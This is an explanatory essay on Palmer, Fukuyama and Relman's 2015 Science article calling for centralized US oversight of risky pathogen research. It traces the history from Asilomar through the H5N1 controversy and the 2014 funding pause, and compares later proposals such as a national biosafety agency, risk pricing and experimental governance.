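# Palmer, Fukuyama and Relman's "A More Systematic Approach to Biological Risk" (Science, 2015)

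## The dispute over dangerous pathogen research before December 2015

Megan Palmer, Francis Fukuyama and David Relman, three scholars at Stanford University, published "A More Systematic Approach to Biological Risk" in *Science* in December 2015. The article is about how the United States oversees biological research that could do great harm if an organism escaped from a laboratory or someone misused the results. They argued that this oversight needed new leadership and a sober look at the legacy of the 1975 Asilomar conference, where scientists agreed on safety rules for genetic engineering. For the previous fourteen months, the US government had withheld new funding from certain experiments with influenza and two coronaviruses, and it had not yet decided what to do next.

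Much of the dispute's vocabulary dates from after 2001, when letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States. In 2004 a National Research Council committee described a "dual use dilemma" in biotechnology. Dual-use research is done for good ends, but someone could also use its results to cause harm. Much biology fits that description, so the government uses a narrower category, dual-use research of concern (DURC), for life science research that it judges directly open to serious misuse.

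Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger properties. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025), the term covers a broad area of science, but US policy has applied it to only a small part. The dispute was over work that may make a pathogen more transmissible or more harmful, especially when the result is a potential pandemic pathogen, one likely to spread widely among people and cause serious disease.

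The dispute concerned both biosafety, which guards against accidental exposure or release, and biosecurity, which guards against theft, misuse or deliberate release of agents and knowledge. A well-sealed laboratory can prevent a leak, for example, but it cannot prevent a reader from misusing a published paper. At a December 2014 workshop summarized in the National Academies' *Potential Risks and Benefits of Gain-of-Function Research* (2015), Carol Linden, a federal biodefense official, stressed that the two fall under different legal and policy regimes and that biosafety measures alone cannot address biosecurity risks.

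### Asilomar and the NIH

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and colleagues published a letter asking scientists to suspend research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different species. They feared that a common laboratory bacterium, whose species also lives in the human gut, might pick up genes for toxins, antibiotic resistance or cancer. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, scientists everywhere observed the moratorium. In February 1975 about 150 of them met at Asilomar, in California, with a few lawyers and 16 journalists, to decide whether to lift it.

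The Asilomar participants decided, though not unanimously, that most of the work should go ahead under safeguards. The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* sets out two principles: researchers should build containment into the design of an experiment, and they should match its strength to the estimated risk. The participants sorted experiments into four levels, from minimal to high risk, with precautions for each. They deferred a few, including work with DNA from highly dangerous pathogens. They admitted that their first estimates would be "difficult and intuitive" and expected to revise the rules as knowledge grew. The statement covers only accidents, not theft or deliberate misuse.

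The recommendations then went to a committee of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of biomedical research, which issued binding guidelines for its grantees in July 1976. Legislators at every level of government proposed legal controls during the 1970s, but none became law. The NIH did not need a law to run this safety system, because it funded the vast majority of recombinant DNA projects and could withdraw the money.

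Many scientists regard this as the model of scientific self-governance, in which researchers judge the risks of their work and set its rules. Imperiale and Casadevall (2025), in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*, call it a remarkable success and note that even companies without NIH grants chose to comply, though they acknowledge long-running criticism about who was included. In January 2015 *Pathogen Security* drew a more political lesson, that scientists had avoided restrictive legislation by acting early.

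After 2001, US policy also built on Asilomar. The 2004 committee, quoted by Smith and Kamradt-Scott (2014) in *Antipodal Biosecurity*, wrote that "we now need to build upon the Asilomar experience" and listed seven types of experiment that deserved extra scrutiny. Its report also inspired the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of outside experts that advises the government but cannot forbid anything.

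### Bird flu and the first DURC policy

H5N1 is a bird flu virus that rarely infects people and does not spread easily between them, but it has killed around 60 percent of those known to have caught it. In late 2011 two NIH-funded teams, led by Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin and Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands, submitted papers on whether the virus could become transmissible among mammals. The journals asked the NSABB for a security review. *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens* (Shinomiya, Minari and colleagues, 2022) recounts that no one had settled who could withhold publicly funded results at that late stage, or on what grounds. In March 2012, after hearing from both teams, the board recommended publishing Kawaoka's revised paper in full and Fouchier's after further revision.

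Influenza researchers had meanwhile declared a voluntary 60-day moratorium, which lasted a year. They ended it in January 2013, stating that "the benefits of this work outweigh the risks". Simon Wain-Hobson, an HIV researcher at the Pasteur Institute, objected in *Nature* that the researchers had lifted it without input from funders, governments or international bodies. He asked who made the rules, and who would compensate the victims if a virus escaped. Although a voluntary pause had calmed the public in 1975, this one left other virologists unconvinced. In December 2013, 56 scientists wrote to the president of the European Commission to ask for a proper analysis of risks and benefits.

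The US government had by then acted twice. Early in 2013 health officials published seven criteria for funding this kind of H5N1 work, among them that no safer method could answer the same question. Before that, on 29 March 2012, came the first DURC policy, with a review in four steps that Lev and Samimian-Darash (2014), in *Biosecurity Policy in the US*, lay out:

1. Does the project involve one of 15 listed pathogens and toxins?
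2. Does it include one of seven listed types of experiment?
3. If both, does it meet the definition of DURC, meaning that one can reasonably expect results that someone, the scientists themselves included, could directly misapply to pose a significant threat with broad consequences?
4. If so, do the benefits justify the risks, and should the government change the design, limit publication or end the funding?

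Lev and Samimian-Darash think the policy's weak point is its last step, which leaves scientists to weigh benefits against risks. Scientists can judge how useful a result is and how bad its misuse would be, but they cannot know whether any group intends to misuse it. Intelligence agencies hold that information and are unlikely to share it. Scientists can therefore only make educated guesses, and Lev and Samimian-Darash expect that some dangerous work will be approved and some harmless work curtailed.

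The NIH was supporting more than 50,000 projects a year. Fewer than 800 involved a listed agent, and the agency designated 10 of them as DURC. Smith and Kamradt-Scott take these figures as evidence that a funder can police dangerous research without burdening other researchers. The result also depended heavily on the list, because the review went no further if a project's pathogen was not on it. A second policy, in September 2014, made universities responsible for policing such research, with their funding at stake. Critics immediately complained that it did not deal with gain-of-function research, as Newsday's *White House halts funding for flu virus experiments* reported.

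### The accidents of 2014 and the funding pause

The government changed course because of a series of mishaps in its own laboratories. In March 2014 a shipment of mild bird flu virus to an Agriculture Department laboratory turned out to contain H5N1. In June the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) disclosed that about 75 employees might have come into contact with live anthrax, because one of its laboratories had sent out samples it had not fully inactivated. In July staff found six forgotten vials of smallpox virus in a government laboratory on the NIH campus, although only two sites in the world may officially hold it.

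Nobody fell ill, and none of these incidents involved gain-of-function experiments. But the CDC and the NIH, which jointly publish the country's standard manual on laboratory safety, had made the errors, so it was hard to keep taking good containment for granted.

On 17 October 2014 the U.S. Government (2014) announced the funding pause. It would release no new money for projects that could reasonably be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful, or more transmissible through the air, in mammals. (SARS and MERS are severe respiratory diseases caused by coronaviruses.) Testing of naturally occurring viruses could generally continue, and an agency head could grant an exception if public health or national security urgently required the work. The government asked everyone else doing such research, with or without federal money, to stop voluntarily. According to the Congressional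 Research Service (2025), the pause affected 18 projects and contracts, seven of which later received exemptions.

During the pause, the NSABB was to weigh the risks and benefits of the research, compare it with potentially safer approaches and recommend a policy, with public meetings held at the National Academies. The plan allowed less than a year for all of this, but it fell far behind schedule. Gryphon Scientific, the consulting firm the NIH had hired to do the formal assessment, delivered a draft of roughly 1,000 pages in December 2015, and the pause lasted until December 2017.

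Harvey Fineberg, who chaired the planning of the workshops, thought the important effect was on the burden of proof. In 2011 the NSABB had to justify any limit on publication. According to National Academies rapporteurs, Fineberg argued that the burden had since shifted toward those who wanted to do the experiments.

### The case for each side

At the December 2014 workshop, Stacey Schultz-Cherry of St. Jude Children's Research Hospital gave the most concrete argument for gain-of-function studies. Her institution helps the World Health Organization choose the strains for flu vaccines. New animal viruses appear constantly, and no one can make a vaccine against all of them, so someone has to rank them. She explained that gain-of-function studies had identified genetic markers associated with easier spread. When an H5 virus circulating in Cambodia was found to carry some of these markers, the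 finding was the persuasive reason to start on a vaccine. Others added that the techniques help scientists build animal models of new diseases such as MERS, and that nobody can predict what basic research will yield.

Christophe Fraser, an epidemiologist at Imperial College London, questioned the extent of this benefit. He told the National Academies meeting that H5N1, MERS and Ebola had all been recognized as threats before anyone did the contested experiments, and that when the world had missed an emerging virus, the usual reason was a gap in surveillance. Colin Russell of Cambridge added that a mutation that matters in one strain may not matter in another. Schultz-Cherry agreed, but argued that scientists needed more of these studies because they could not yet predict a virus's behavior from its genes. Vaccine producers disagreed among themselves about whether the methods were essential.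 The Cambodian case does show a real use, but it supports gain-of-function knowledge in general more than it supports the few riskiest experiments.

Marc Lipsitch, a Harvard epidemiologist and critic of the research, estimated the risk of an accident from the recorded rate of infections among workers in US laboratories that handle the most tightly regulated pathogens. He calculated that each year of such work in one high-containment laboratory carried a 0.01 to 0.1 percent chance of a pandemic that would kill between 2 million and 1.4 billion people. At the higher probability, the expected deaths are between 2,000 and 1.4 million per laboratory per year. At the lower probability, the bottom of the range drops to 200. Lipsitch conceded that the most likely result in any year was no pandemic, and argued that safer methods could supply most of the knowledge.

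Fouchier replied, "I prefer no numbers rather than ridiculous numbers that make no sense". His own calculations gave a far lower risk. The official record gave him some support. For 2005 to 2012, it showed 1,059 reported releases of regulated agents, ten resulting infections among workers and no known spread to the public. But that record covered only some pathogens, and participants pointed out that nobody knew how many high-containment laboratories the country had. With such limited data, neither man's figure could settle much. Lipsitch's argument still holds if his inputs are considerably wrong, though, because the worst outcome would be so harmful.

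The risk of misuse was even harder to estimate. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist, pointed out that a would-be attacker had plenty of pathogens to choose from without any gain-of-function work, but she acknowledged that publishing the sequences of new pandemic strains lowers the barriers to misuse. Several participants noted that the debate had shifted from security to safety since 2011. One of them, Koos van der Bruggen of the Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences, warned against assuming that solving the safety problem would also solve the security problem.

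### Relman's six considerations

Relman, a year before the *Science* article, opened the workshop's discussion of risk. He listed six matters that the coming assessment should take into account:

- the properties of newly created strains, their consequences, and alternative ways to get the knowledge;
- trends in science and technology;
- how risks and benefits fall across the world, what weight each deserves, and whether the result is just;
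- the possible kinds of misuse, under both safety and security;
- the moral responsibilities of scientists, and public trust;
- the assessment and mitigation of risk.

The dispute was only partly about calculation. Relman's technical worry was limited to the deliberate creation of agents that combine high transmissibility with high pathogenicity, and perhaps resistance to existing treatments. He thought there were very few such experiments, and that other approaches would nearly always supply the knowledge scientists needed. But he held that some experiments should not be done. His larger concern was that the ability to do them was spreading to more people, in more places, with more varied motives, and he thought oversight would have to spread in the same way. He also asked for democratic and deliberative decisions, under "neutral sponsors and hosts".

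### Who oversaw what in late 2015

| Overseer | What it covered | Its leverage |
|---|---|---|
| Universities and other research institutions | Local safety review of proposed work; DURC review under the 2014 policy | Approval or refusal of a project |
| NIH and other federal funders | Recombinant DNA guidelines, DURC policies, H5N1 criteria, the funding pause | Money |
| Federal Select Agent Program, run by the CDC and the Agriculture Department | Possession, use and transfer of listed pathogens and toxins, whoever pays | Legal penalties |
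| NSABB | Policy questions the government put to it | Advice only |

The quality of campus committees, the first layer of review, varied by institution. The University of Wisconsin had reviewed Kawaoka's influenza protocol more than 40 times since 2006, but one workshop speaker said such committees "vary enormously in competence". Smith and Kamradt-Scott warned that federal funders risked losing public trust if researchers from a field dominated the bodies that reviewed it.

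The largest gap in oversight was privately funded research. Only the select agent program carried enforceable legal penalties, and it applied only to listed organisms, which at the end of 2014 did not include the MERS virus. No overarching federal law covered the rest, and there was still none when the Congressional Research Service reviewed the field years later in *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity*. A company that used its own funds to study an unlisted pathogen could therefore fall outside nearly all of these rules. It is uncertain how much research this left out in 2015, but Gryphon Scientific estimated in 2023 that the private sector did about a quarter of US research on human pathogens.

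On 28 October 2015 the Blue Ribbon Study Panel on Biodefense, a bipartisan group of former officials led by former senator Joseph Lieberman and former homeland security secretary Tom Ridge, published *A National Blueprint for Biodefense*. The panel concluded that the United States remained dangerously vulnerable to biological threats, and that the root cause was the absence of strong central leadership. It counted up to a dozen departments and agencies and more than fifty political appointees with some part in biodefense, most of them acting independently, with no single leader, comprehensive strategy or unified budget. It recommended putting the vice president in charge, with authority over budgets and a coordinating council at the White House.

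The panel cited the 2014 accidents as evidence, but its subject was defense against attacks and outbreaks. Its main proposal for controlling research was to overhaul the select agent program, partly because the members thought the existing rules discouraged scientists from taking part. The panel largely did not address who should decide whether a dangerous experiment goes ahead.

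## What the article argues and proposes

The three authors came from different fields. Palmer trained as a scientist and engineer before moving into policy. According to the Long Now Foundation's short biography, *Megan Palmer*, she spent five years directing policy research at a center for synthetic biology, the design of organisms for chosen purposes. At Stanford she studied how security changes as biotechnology becomes easier to use. Fukuyama is a political scientist, and his public comments on the article were mostly about how governments behave. Relman, an infectious disease specialist, co-directed Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC). He had served on the NSABB and, as Shinomiya and colleagues note, co-chaired a National Research Council report on biosecurity and globalization.

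What follows draws on Stanford's summary of the article, interviews the authors gave in 2015 and later papers that cite it.

The one-sentence summary published with *A More Systematic Approach to Biological Risk* calls for "new leadership and a sober assessment of the legacy of Asilomar". Stanford University's news service, Stanford Report, connected the two more clearly in *U.S. needs a new approach for governance of risky research*, published the same day. It reported that leadership on the risks of biotechnology had changed little since the mid-1970s, while the science had changed a great deal.

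### The diagnosis

The argument begins with what Relman described to Stanford Report as "an increasing number of unusually risky experiments", with more laboratories developing novel pathogens with pandemic potential. He gave examples but no count. As at the 2014 workshop, only a few experiments worried him. In an earlier 2015 interview, Stanford CISAC's *Containing the Risks of Bioengineered Super Viruses*, he asked for more kinds of tools to regulate these experiments and said he did not want to "simply shut down the work".

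Palmer was concerned about who judges these experiments, saying that the country relied on "really a narrow set of technical experts" to assess risk. A virologist is well placed to judge whether a laboratory can contain a virus, but has no special authority on how much risk the public should bear for a possible vaccine. *A New Synthesis for Dual Use Research of Concern* similarly argues that the scientists closest to an experiment cannot decide alone which risks are worth taking, and that the decision also needs other scientists, public health experts and ethicists.

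Fukuyama added that many agencies responsible for safety also had other interests. His example was the NIH, which tries both to promote research and to stop dangerous research, aims that he said "sometimes" conflict. The bird flu dispute shows how this can happen without bad faith. The NIH had funded both of the contested H5N1 projects, so a finding that they should never have started would also have been a judgment on its own decision to fund them.

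*Concepts to Bolster Biorisk Management* (2022), a later paper on managing biosafety and biosecurity as one system, cites the *Science* article for two further faults in oversight: few means of enforcement and underdeveloped ways of measuring performance. It also suggests what better measures might be. Institutions mostly look at laboratory outcomes, such as accidents, but they could also track what happens earlier, such as how many violations staff report and how often a review committee rejects a proposal. A committee that has never rejected anything may have excellent applicants, or it may not be reviewing proposals carefully, and at present an outsider cannot tell which.

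Palmer told Stanford Report that the country had neither the procedures nor the public information to judge how much the benefits and risks mattered, and that it would "continue to be reactive" until that changed. The record up to 2015 supports her. The first DURC policy came after the bird flu manuscripts, and the funding pause came after the accidents of 2014. Relman called the system "piecemeal, ad hoc and uncoordinated". A decade later, *A possible turning point for research governance in the life sciences* still described a patchwork. It reported, from surveys and interviews with biosafety officers and scientists, that institutions varied significantly in how they interpreted the federal rules.

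### Asilomar and the "culture of invincibility"

Palmer called scientific self-governance an essential element of oversight. Left unchecked, though, she said it could lead to a "culture of invincibility over time".

Success could cause this. Catastrophic accidents are rare even where the risk is unacceptable, so a group that judges its own work will nearly always find that its past decisions turned out well. Even at Marc Lipsitch's higher estimate of the risk of a pandemic, 0.1 percent per laboratory per year, ten laboratories working for ten years would have about a 90 percent chance of causing none. Their clean record would be only weak evidence that they had judged the risks correctly, but the people who worked there might easily overrate it.

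Asilomar's legacy raises a similar problem. Imperiale and Casadevall, who admire the conference, write that the fears expressed there appear to have been "greatly overstated" and that the guidelines were later loosened. Scientists began cautiously and relaxed the rules as they learned more, which a defender of self-governance can fairly call a success. But if the hazard was small all along, the rules never had to prevent a disaster, and their record is weak evidence of how well the same approach would handle a virus already known to kill people. The 1975 participants had also set aside deliberate misuse, which by 2015 was half of the problem.

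The NIH had revised its guidelines many times since 1975, and the article does not claim otherwise. But the assumption that technical experts should decide, working through the agency that funds them, had changed much less.

Relman had once put more faith in scientists governing themselves. In a commentary in *Nature Immunology*, Relman (2010) cited Asilomar as a precedent for norms of responsible behavior. He recommended "partnership, relationship-building and guidance, rather than regulation", and argued that an alert community of scientists is "more effective than any piece of legislation or regulation". He reasoned that a colleague in the same field is more likely than an outsider to notice that someone is behaving oddly.

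That argument still works well for catching a person with harmful intentions, but it is much weaker for the cases that dominated the next five years, in which respected scientists did risky work openly and for good reasons. Their colleagues had nothing to detect, and many agreed with them about the benefits. By August 2015, Relman and Lipsitch were arguing in *New Game, New Rules* (*Foreign Affairs*) that existing oversight was ill-equipped for the risks of biological engineering.

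There are still good reasons to keep scientists involved. *Global Catastrophic Risk and the Drivers of Scientist Attitudes Towards Policy* reports interviews with scientists about who should govern dangerous technologies. One respondent worried about putting "the foxes in charge of the chicken coop". Another thought self-government was the only real option, because the knowledge needed to make policy is at the cutting edge of research. One said of biotechnology that scientists were not desperate to govern themselves, but "we can't get anyone else to govern us". That last remark is close to the view of Palmer, Fukuyama and Relman, who argue that self-governance is necessary but that someone else also has to take responsibility.

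### The proposals

The article's main proposal was to put a single top-ranking government official, such as a special assistant to the president, in charge of overseeing safety and security across the life sciences and related technologies, with a supporting committee. This official was meant to coordinate agencies that had been acting separately, and to work outside the NIH so that the NIH would not be monitoring grants it had awarded. The committee could also bring in the wider range of people Palmer wanted, although Stanford Report does not say who would sit on it. Moving the job to the White House would not remove every conflict of interest, since presidents also want a successful biotechnology industry.

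Palmer, Fukuyama and Relman also wanted the new leadership to coordinate the regulatory powers needed to ensure accountability and information sharing. Enforcement was weak because, outside the select agent program, the government's main sanction was to withdraw money. Palmer also described a lack of information, which arose partly because, as Stanford CISAC noted, many laboratory accidents are underreported. A laboratory has little reason to publicize a mistake that might cost it a grant, so other laboratories do not learn from it.

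Fukuyama knew that this would be contentious. "It's a big step to call for a new regulator", he said, "because in general we have too much regulation". But he and his co-authors felt that nobody was responding properly to a lot of the dangers, and he thought regulation was justified in this area despite its drawbacks.

His comparison with nuclear weapons explains why the task is difficult. "Unlike nuclear weapons, it doesn't take large-scale labs", he said, and dangerous biology does not take much capacity either. A government trying to stop the spread of nuclear weapons can concentrate on scarce materials and large, conspicuous plants, but biology offers few such points of control. This makes better oversight more urgent, but it also limits what an official in Washington could achieve. If dangerous work can happen in many small laboratories, the official would still depend on the scientists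 in them to recognize and report problems. That is probably the best argument for the authors' view that self-governance is essential.

Fukuyama also called for strong international mechanisms to encourage other countries to support responsible research. He wanted to avoid "a kind of arms race phenomenon", in which each country does risky research and declines to reduce the risks because it fears that others will get ahead. A country might prefer that everyone be careful but not want to be careful alone. US rules alone could not solve this. They applied to Ron Fouchier's laboratory in the Netherlands only because the NIH funded the work, and would not have applied to a project that another government funded.

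The last recommendation was to invest in research centers that would study oversight itself. Most biosecurity money goes to science or to preparedness, and few people are employed to study whether the rules work. Such centers could develop the missing measures of performance and examine new technologies before a crisis. Palmer had given an example earlier in 2015, when scientists came close to engineering yeast that could make morphine from sugar and news coverage focused on home-brewed heroin. She urged regulators and scientists "to avoid reactive quick fixes" and said "we have time to get ahead of this problem". She wanted safeguards built into organizations as well as into the organisms. The recommendation addressed a real gap, though it also favored the field of Palmer, Fukuyama and Relman, who worked at a center of this kind.

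### One experiment under the 2015 rules

Relman and Lipsitch had called the flu controversy "a relatively easy test case", in a passage that the Harvard Chan School quotes. In December 2015, Relman criticized an experiment that was a harder case. To get a better model of human disease, researchers at the Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center had used a respiratory virus to carry the gene-editing tool CRISPR into mice, where it altered the animals' DNA and caused cancer. Relman said they had created "in my mind, a very dangerous virus" and had shown others how to make similar ones.

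Stanford Report printed his judgment without a reply from the laboratory. Researchers often disable such viruses so they cannot reproduce, and they can choose editing targets specific to mice. Either precaution would greatly reduce the danger to people. The case is still useful because it shows which reviewers would have had to consider the question. The reconstruction below is an inference from the rules in force in late 2015, not from records of the project.

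The first reviewer would have been the center's own biosafety committee, which reviews laboratory procedures and practices, according to *Improving U.S. Biosafety and Biosecurity*. *Pathogen Security* explains that the NIH guidelines cover all recombinant DNA work at an institution that receives any federal funds for it. According to *Rethinking governance of synthetic cells*, the guidelines sort experiments into predefined categories and infer risk largely from the source of the genetic material and the hazard posed by the parent organism, so a mild parent virus suggests a modest risk. A good committee could look beyond the parent virus and ask what the altered virus was able to do, but its main task would be to set the right level of containment, not to judge whether the published method might help someone else make something worse.

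Probably no one outside the university would have been required to review the work. The DURC list did not include the common respiratory viruses that laboratories use to carry genes, and the funding pause did not cover them. The select agent program also worked from a list, and the NSABB did not routinely review individual projects.

Under the Stanford proposals, one official would have been responsible for noticing that gap. The official might have told campus committees to refer unusual cases upward, or asked agencies to judge an experiment by what its product could do as well as by the name of the pathogen. A broader panel could then have weighed the value of the cancer model against the risk of spreading the method, and might well have approved the work, especially if the virus was disabled. But if the official had kept the existing lists, the project would have passed through in the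 same way.

### Coordinator or regulator

Much therefore depends on what powers the official would hold, which is unclear from published accounts of the article. A special assistant to the president is an adviser who can call agencies together and has influence as long as the president is interested, but cannot fine a university or close a laboratory. Fukuyama, however, spoke of "a new regulator", which normally means a body with legal authority from Congress. According to Stanford's summary, the leadership would coordinate risk management "including regulatory authorities", which could mean that the official would direct powers agencies already had or would need new ones.

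The accounts do not specify the office's budget, whether it could overrule the NIH on a particular grant, or whether it would review experiments before they began or only before publication. They also do not describe how it would choose which experiments to review. The bird flu case had shown that reviewing work only before publication is awkward, because the virus already exists by then.

It is just as uncertain whether the proposal would reach private laboratories. Relman wanted a "holistic" approach that included industry, whose self-funded research largely escaped the existing rules. A White House coordinator could change the conditions attached to federal grants fairly quickly, but those conditions would not bind a company without a grant. The government would probably have needed a new law for that.

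## Rival answers and where they part

Palmer, Fukuyama and Relman thought scientific self-governance was necessary but not sufficient, and wanted a senior official to take responsibility for oversight. Other critics of US oversight disagreed about how much of the old system to keep. Some would let scientists keep leading oversight but change the question they ask about an experiment, while others would give all oversight to a new agency with legal authority. Two further proposals that cite the 2015 article take different approaches. One would put a price on risk, and the other would test rules before relying on them.

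### Scientists in the lead

In *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation*, the microbiologists Imperiale and Casadevall (2018) propose that the importance of a scientific question should determine how much risk is acceptable in answering it. They think a gain-of-function experiment under safe conditions can be justified if there is a need to know whether an animal virus could spread among mammals. Giving HIV a new route of transmission would not be justified, because it would answer no important medical question. Both served on the NSABB for its first nine years, and they would keep such advisory bodies, create international ones, and add a national board to help journals decide what to publish.

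Imperiale and Casadevall prefer this test to lists and definitions because they saw the definitions fail. The official definition of DURC covers results that someone could "reasonably" be expected to misuse, and they concluded that most scientists, reviewers and editors cannot make that judgment. In 2013, for example, a journal reported a new botulinum toxin that appeared to resist every available antiserum, and withheld its genetic sequence. Existing antisera later turned out to neutralize it. The editors had acted responsibly on what they knew, but withholding the sequence delayed the work that showed the alarm was mistaken. The case counts against Imperiale and Casadevall's test too, since one can know that a question is important without knowing how dangerous the answer will be.

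Carrie Wolinetz, a former head of science policy at the NIH, defended the existing mix of laws, guidelines and grant conditions before a Senate committee. She argued in *Oversight of U.S. Taxpayer Funded High-Risk Virus Research* (2024) that guidance is easier to update than regulation, and noted that the NIH had amended its recombinant DNA guidelines dozens of times. Rigid rules could also delay vaccines and treatments. She still wanted changes, including a way to report accidents without punishment and more openness about how the government reviews risky projects.

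### A single agency

Supporters of a new agency begin with the gaps between existing agencies. Ritterson and colleagues (2022), in *A Call for a National Agency for Biorisk Management*, pointed out that a patchwork of federal, state and local rules governs the field, although infectious diseases cross state borders.

Gillum, Moritz and Koblentz (2024), in *Establishing a national biosafety and biosecurity agency for the United States*, set out the idea in far more detail. Their agency would run the select agent program, oversee DURC, decide whether research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens should go ahead, and regulate companies that make DNA to order. It would set enforceable laboratory standards, keep a national register of laboratories at the two highest containment levels, inspect them and investigate accidents. It would also take over import permits and the oversight of pathogen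 transport and laboratory animal care. The agency would train biosafety staff and pay for studies of which precautions work, but it would not fund high-risk research itself. Its rules would apply regardless of who funded the work, which would require new legislation.

The design follows five tests of effective oversight from the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress:

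- **Independence:** the overseer is structurally separate from the organizations it oversees.
- **Ability to perform reviews:** it has the access and working knowledge to check compliance.
- **Technical expertise:** it has enough staff who can make sound safety and security assessments.
- **Transparency:** the people most affected can get key information.
- **Enforcement authority:** it has clear and sufficient power to require compliance.

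The 2015 paper proposed a White House official who would have been independent of the NIH. A good committee could have supplied the expertise, but it is doubtful that the official could have enforced the rules. In a 2026 forum in *Issues in Science and Technology*, a National Academies program director observed that the government had originally set up the NSABB to be the type of body Gillum wants. The NSABB had expert members and wrote criteria and guidelines, but it lacked enforcement power and could only advise.

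A white paper from Texas A&M University's Scowcroft Institute, *Envisioning an Independent Bioresponsibility Authority to Safeguard U.S. Leadership in the Life Sciences* (Snyder, Epstein and colleagues, 2025), goes further on independence. Its proposed agency would report directly to the president, who could remove its director only for cause. The agency would have to approve every project involving enhanced potential pandemic pathogens before work began. Universities could still review other DURC themselves, and the agency would overrule them only for an egregious error.

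Some of the researchers consulted for the white paper feared that new oversight would slow their work. Snyder and colleagues reply that the present rules are already expensive. One high-containment institution told them it spent over a million dollars and a thousand staff hours a year on compliance. They expect a single rulebook to remove duplicate inspections, which is a plausible saving, though nobody has measured it.

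### A price on risk

The government's study of gain-of-function research, done by Gryphon Scientific, put numbers on the risk of accidents but described the benefits only in words, so nobody could subtract one from the other. In response, Farquhar, Cotton-Barratt and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Pricing Externalities to Balance Public Risks and Benefits of Research*, propose estimating only the risk. An assessor multiplies the probability of each possible accident by the harm it would cause, adds up the results and converts the total into money. That sum becomes part of the project's cost, like salaries and equipment, and scientists on the grant committee decide whether the work is worth the full cost.

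Insurers could set the price. Laboratories would have to buy liability cover, and an insurer that set its premiums too low would lose money. A laboratory with safer equipment could pay a lower premium. Alternatively, a public body could estimate the risk and charge the laboratory directly. This would also cover deliberate misuse, where a court might never trace an attack to a particular paper. Farquhar and colleagues cite the 2015 article when they note that private research faces fewer constraints, and that neither applicants nor funders usually include specialists in risk.

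Insurance has worked on a small scale. According to Snyder and colleagues, Switzerland requires laboratories doing moderate- or high-risk work to carry 20 million francs of cover for harm to health and property, and 2 million for harm to the environment. But a pandemic would bankrupt any insurer, so Farquhar and colleagues would cap liability, much as US law does for nuclear power, and leave the most extreme risks to regulators. This seriously limits insurance, because most of the expected harm from a potential pandemic pathogen lies above any cap an insurer could accept. Laboratories would also have a reason to hide accidents if their premiums rose afterward, so Farquhar and colleagues suggest forbidding insurers from raising them.

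### Rules as experiments

Evans, Beal and colleagues (2020), in *Embrace experimentation in biosecurity governance*, argue that nobody knows which rules work, because governments rarely check. Palmer is one of the 18 authors, and they cite her 2015 article when calling for better data on whether oversight works. They want anyone who introduces a rule to state the assumptions behind it, decide in advance what would count as success, look for cases the rule missed, and revise it.

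Their main example is iGEM, an annual genetic engineering competition for about 6,000 students and community laboratory members from more than 40 countries. Its organizers screened teams' genetic sequences against those of known pathogens. They reviewed the results and found that the screen raised false alarms and missed worrying work that involved no known pathogen, so they changed it to check what a sequence does. In 2016 a team announced that it was building a gene drive, a genetic change designed to spread through a wild population. The organizers investigated, wrote one of the first policies on gene drives and published what they had learned.

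A student competition produces new cases every year, though, while a rule meant to prevent a pandemic may go decades without a clear test. Evans and colleagues acknowledge that security rules must not fail catastrophically, so they emphasize near misses and other early signals. Their approach is not a full alternative to an agency either, and three of those colleagues, Gillum, Moritz and Epstein, later proposed new agencies. The Federation of American Scientists' *Transforming American Biosecurity* (2026) combines the two ideas by proposing that a consolidated body test new rules in legally protected pilots before imposing them widely.

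### Funding and policing

The best evidence against letting funders police research concerns a federal review committee created in 2017 for work on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens. By 2024 it had received only four projects. Yet in a survey that Snyder and colleagues examined, 53 of the 368 biosafety and biosecurity professionals at federally funded institutions said their workplace did research that might create such pathogens. Snyder and colleagues regard this as an overestimate, since several respondents may share an employer and some may have misunderstood the definition. The gap is still hard to dismiss. It could mean that funders protected their own projects, that researchers failed to flag them, or that officials read a vague definition narrowly, and the process was too closed for outsiders to tell which.

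Wolinetz points to leverage as the funders' great advantage. A university that breaks the terms of a grant can lose federal money, so it tends to treat those terms as law. The NIH's recombinant DNA guidelines already cover some work that the agency does not fund. A funder can also make a foreign laboratory accept inspections that US law could not impose.

An independent body, rather than the funder, could decide whether an experiment's risk is acceptable, and the NIH could then make that body's approval a condition of its grant. Snyder and colleagues propose roughly this, with separate reviews and close coordination. The advocates of independence have the better argument here, at least for the few most dangerous projects.

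### Power and permanence

Franz (2026), in *Getting Serious About Improving Biosafety*, warns that biosecurity has become partisan and that "four-year policy cycles" cannot build the expertise it needs. A White House special assistant would be particularly exposed to these problems, since the next president could leave the post empty. An agency created by law would be harder to abolish, although a hostile president or Congress could still cut its funding, and a director's protection from dismissal would have to withstand a court challenge.

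A coordinator would be quicker to put in place, because a president can appoint one without Congress. Gillum and colleagues concede that political bias against new agencies is strong and that theirs would need new money as well as transferred budgets. They also fear that Congress might wait for a serious accident and then pass a hastily written law.

A coordinator still needs agencies that can do the work. The Federation of American Scientists argues that when White House leaders notice a new biological risk, they have no single agency with the authority to deal with it. The bipartisan National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology reports in *Protect Against the Harms of Biotechnology* that many of the agencies responsible for biosafety and biosecurity regard the work as peripheral to their main missions. An official with direct access to the president could push these agencies to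 give it higher priority, but they would probably return to their old priorities once the president's attention moved elsewhere. The 2015 proposal therefore makes more sense as a first step toward an agency than as a substitute for one.

### Deciding by numbers

Marc Lipsitch and Ron Fouchier never settled their dispute over the probability of a laboratory-caused pandemic. Imperiale and Casadevall note that by some calculations a serious accident is likely in the near future, while by others the chance is near zero. Farquhar and colleagues accept that the estimates are very uncertain but still want them. They argue that a reviewer who refuses to state a number is relying on an unstated one, which nobody can criticize.

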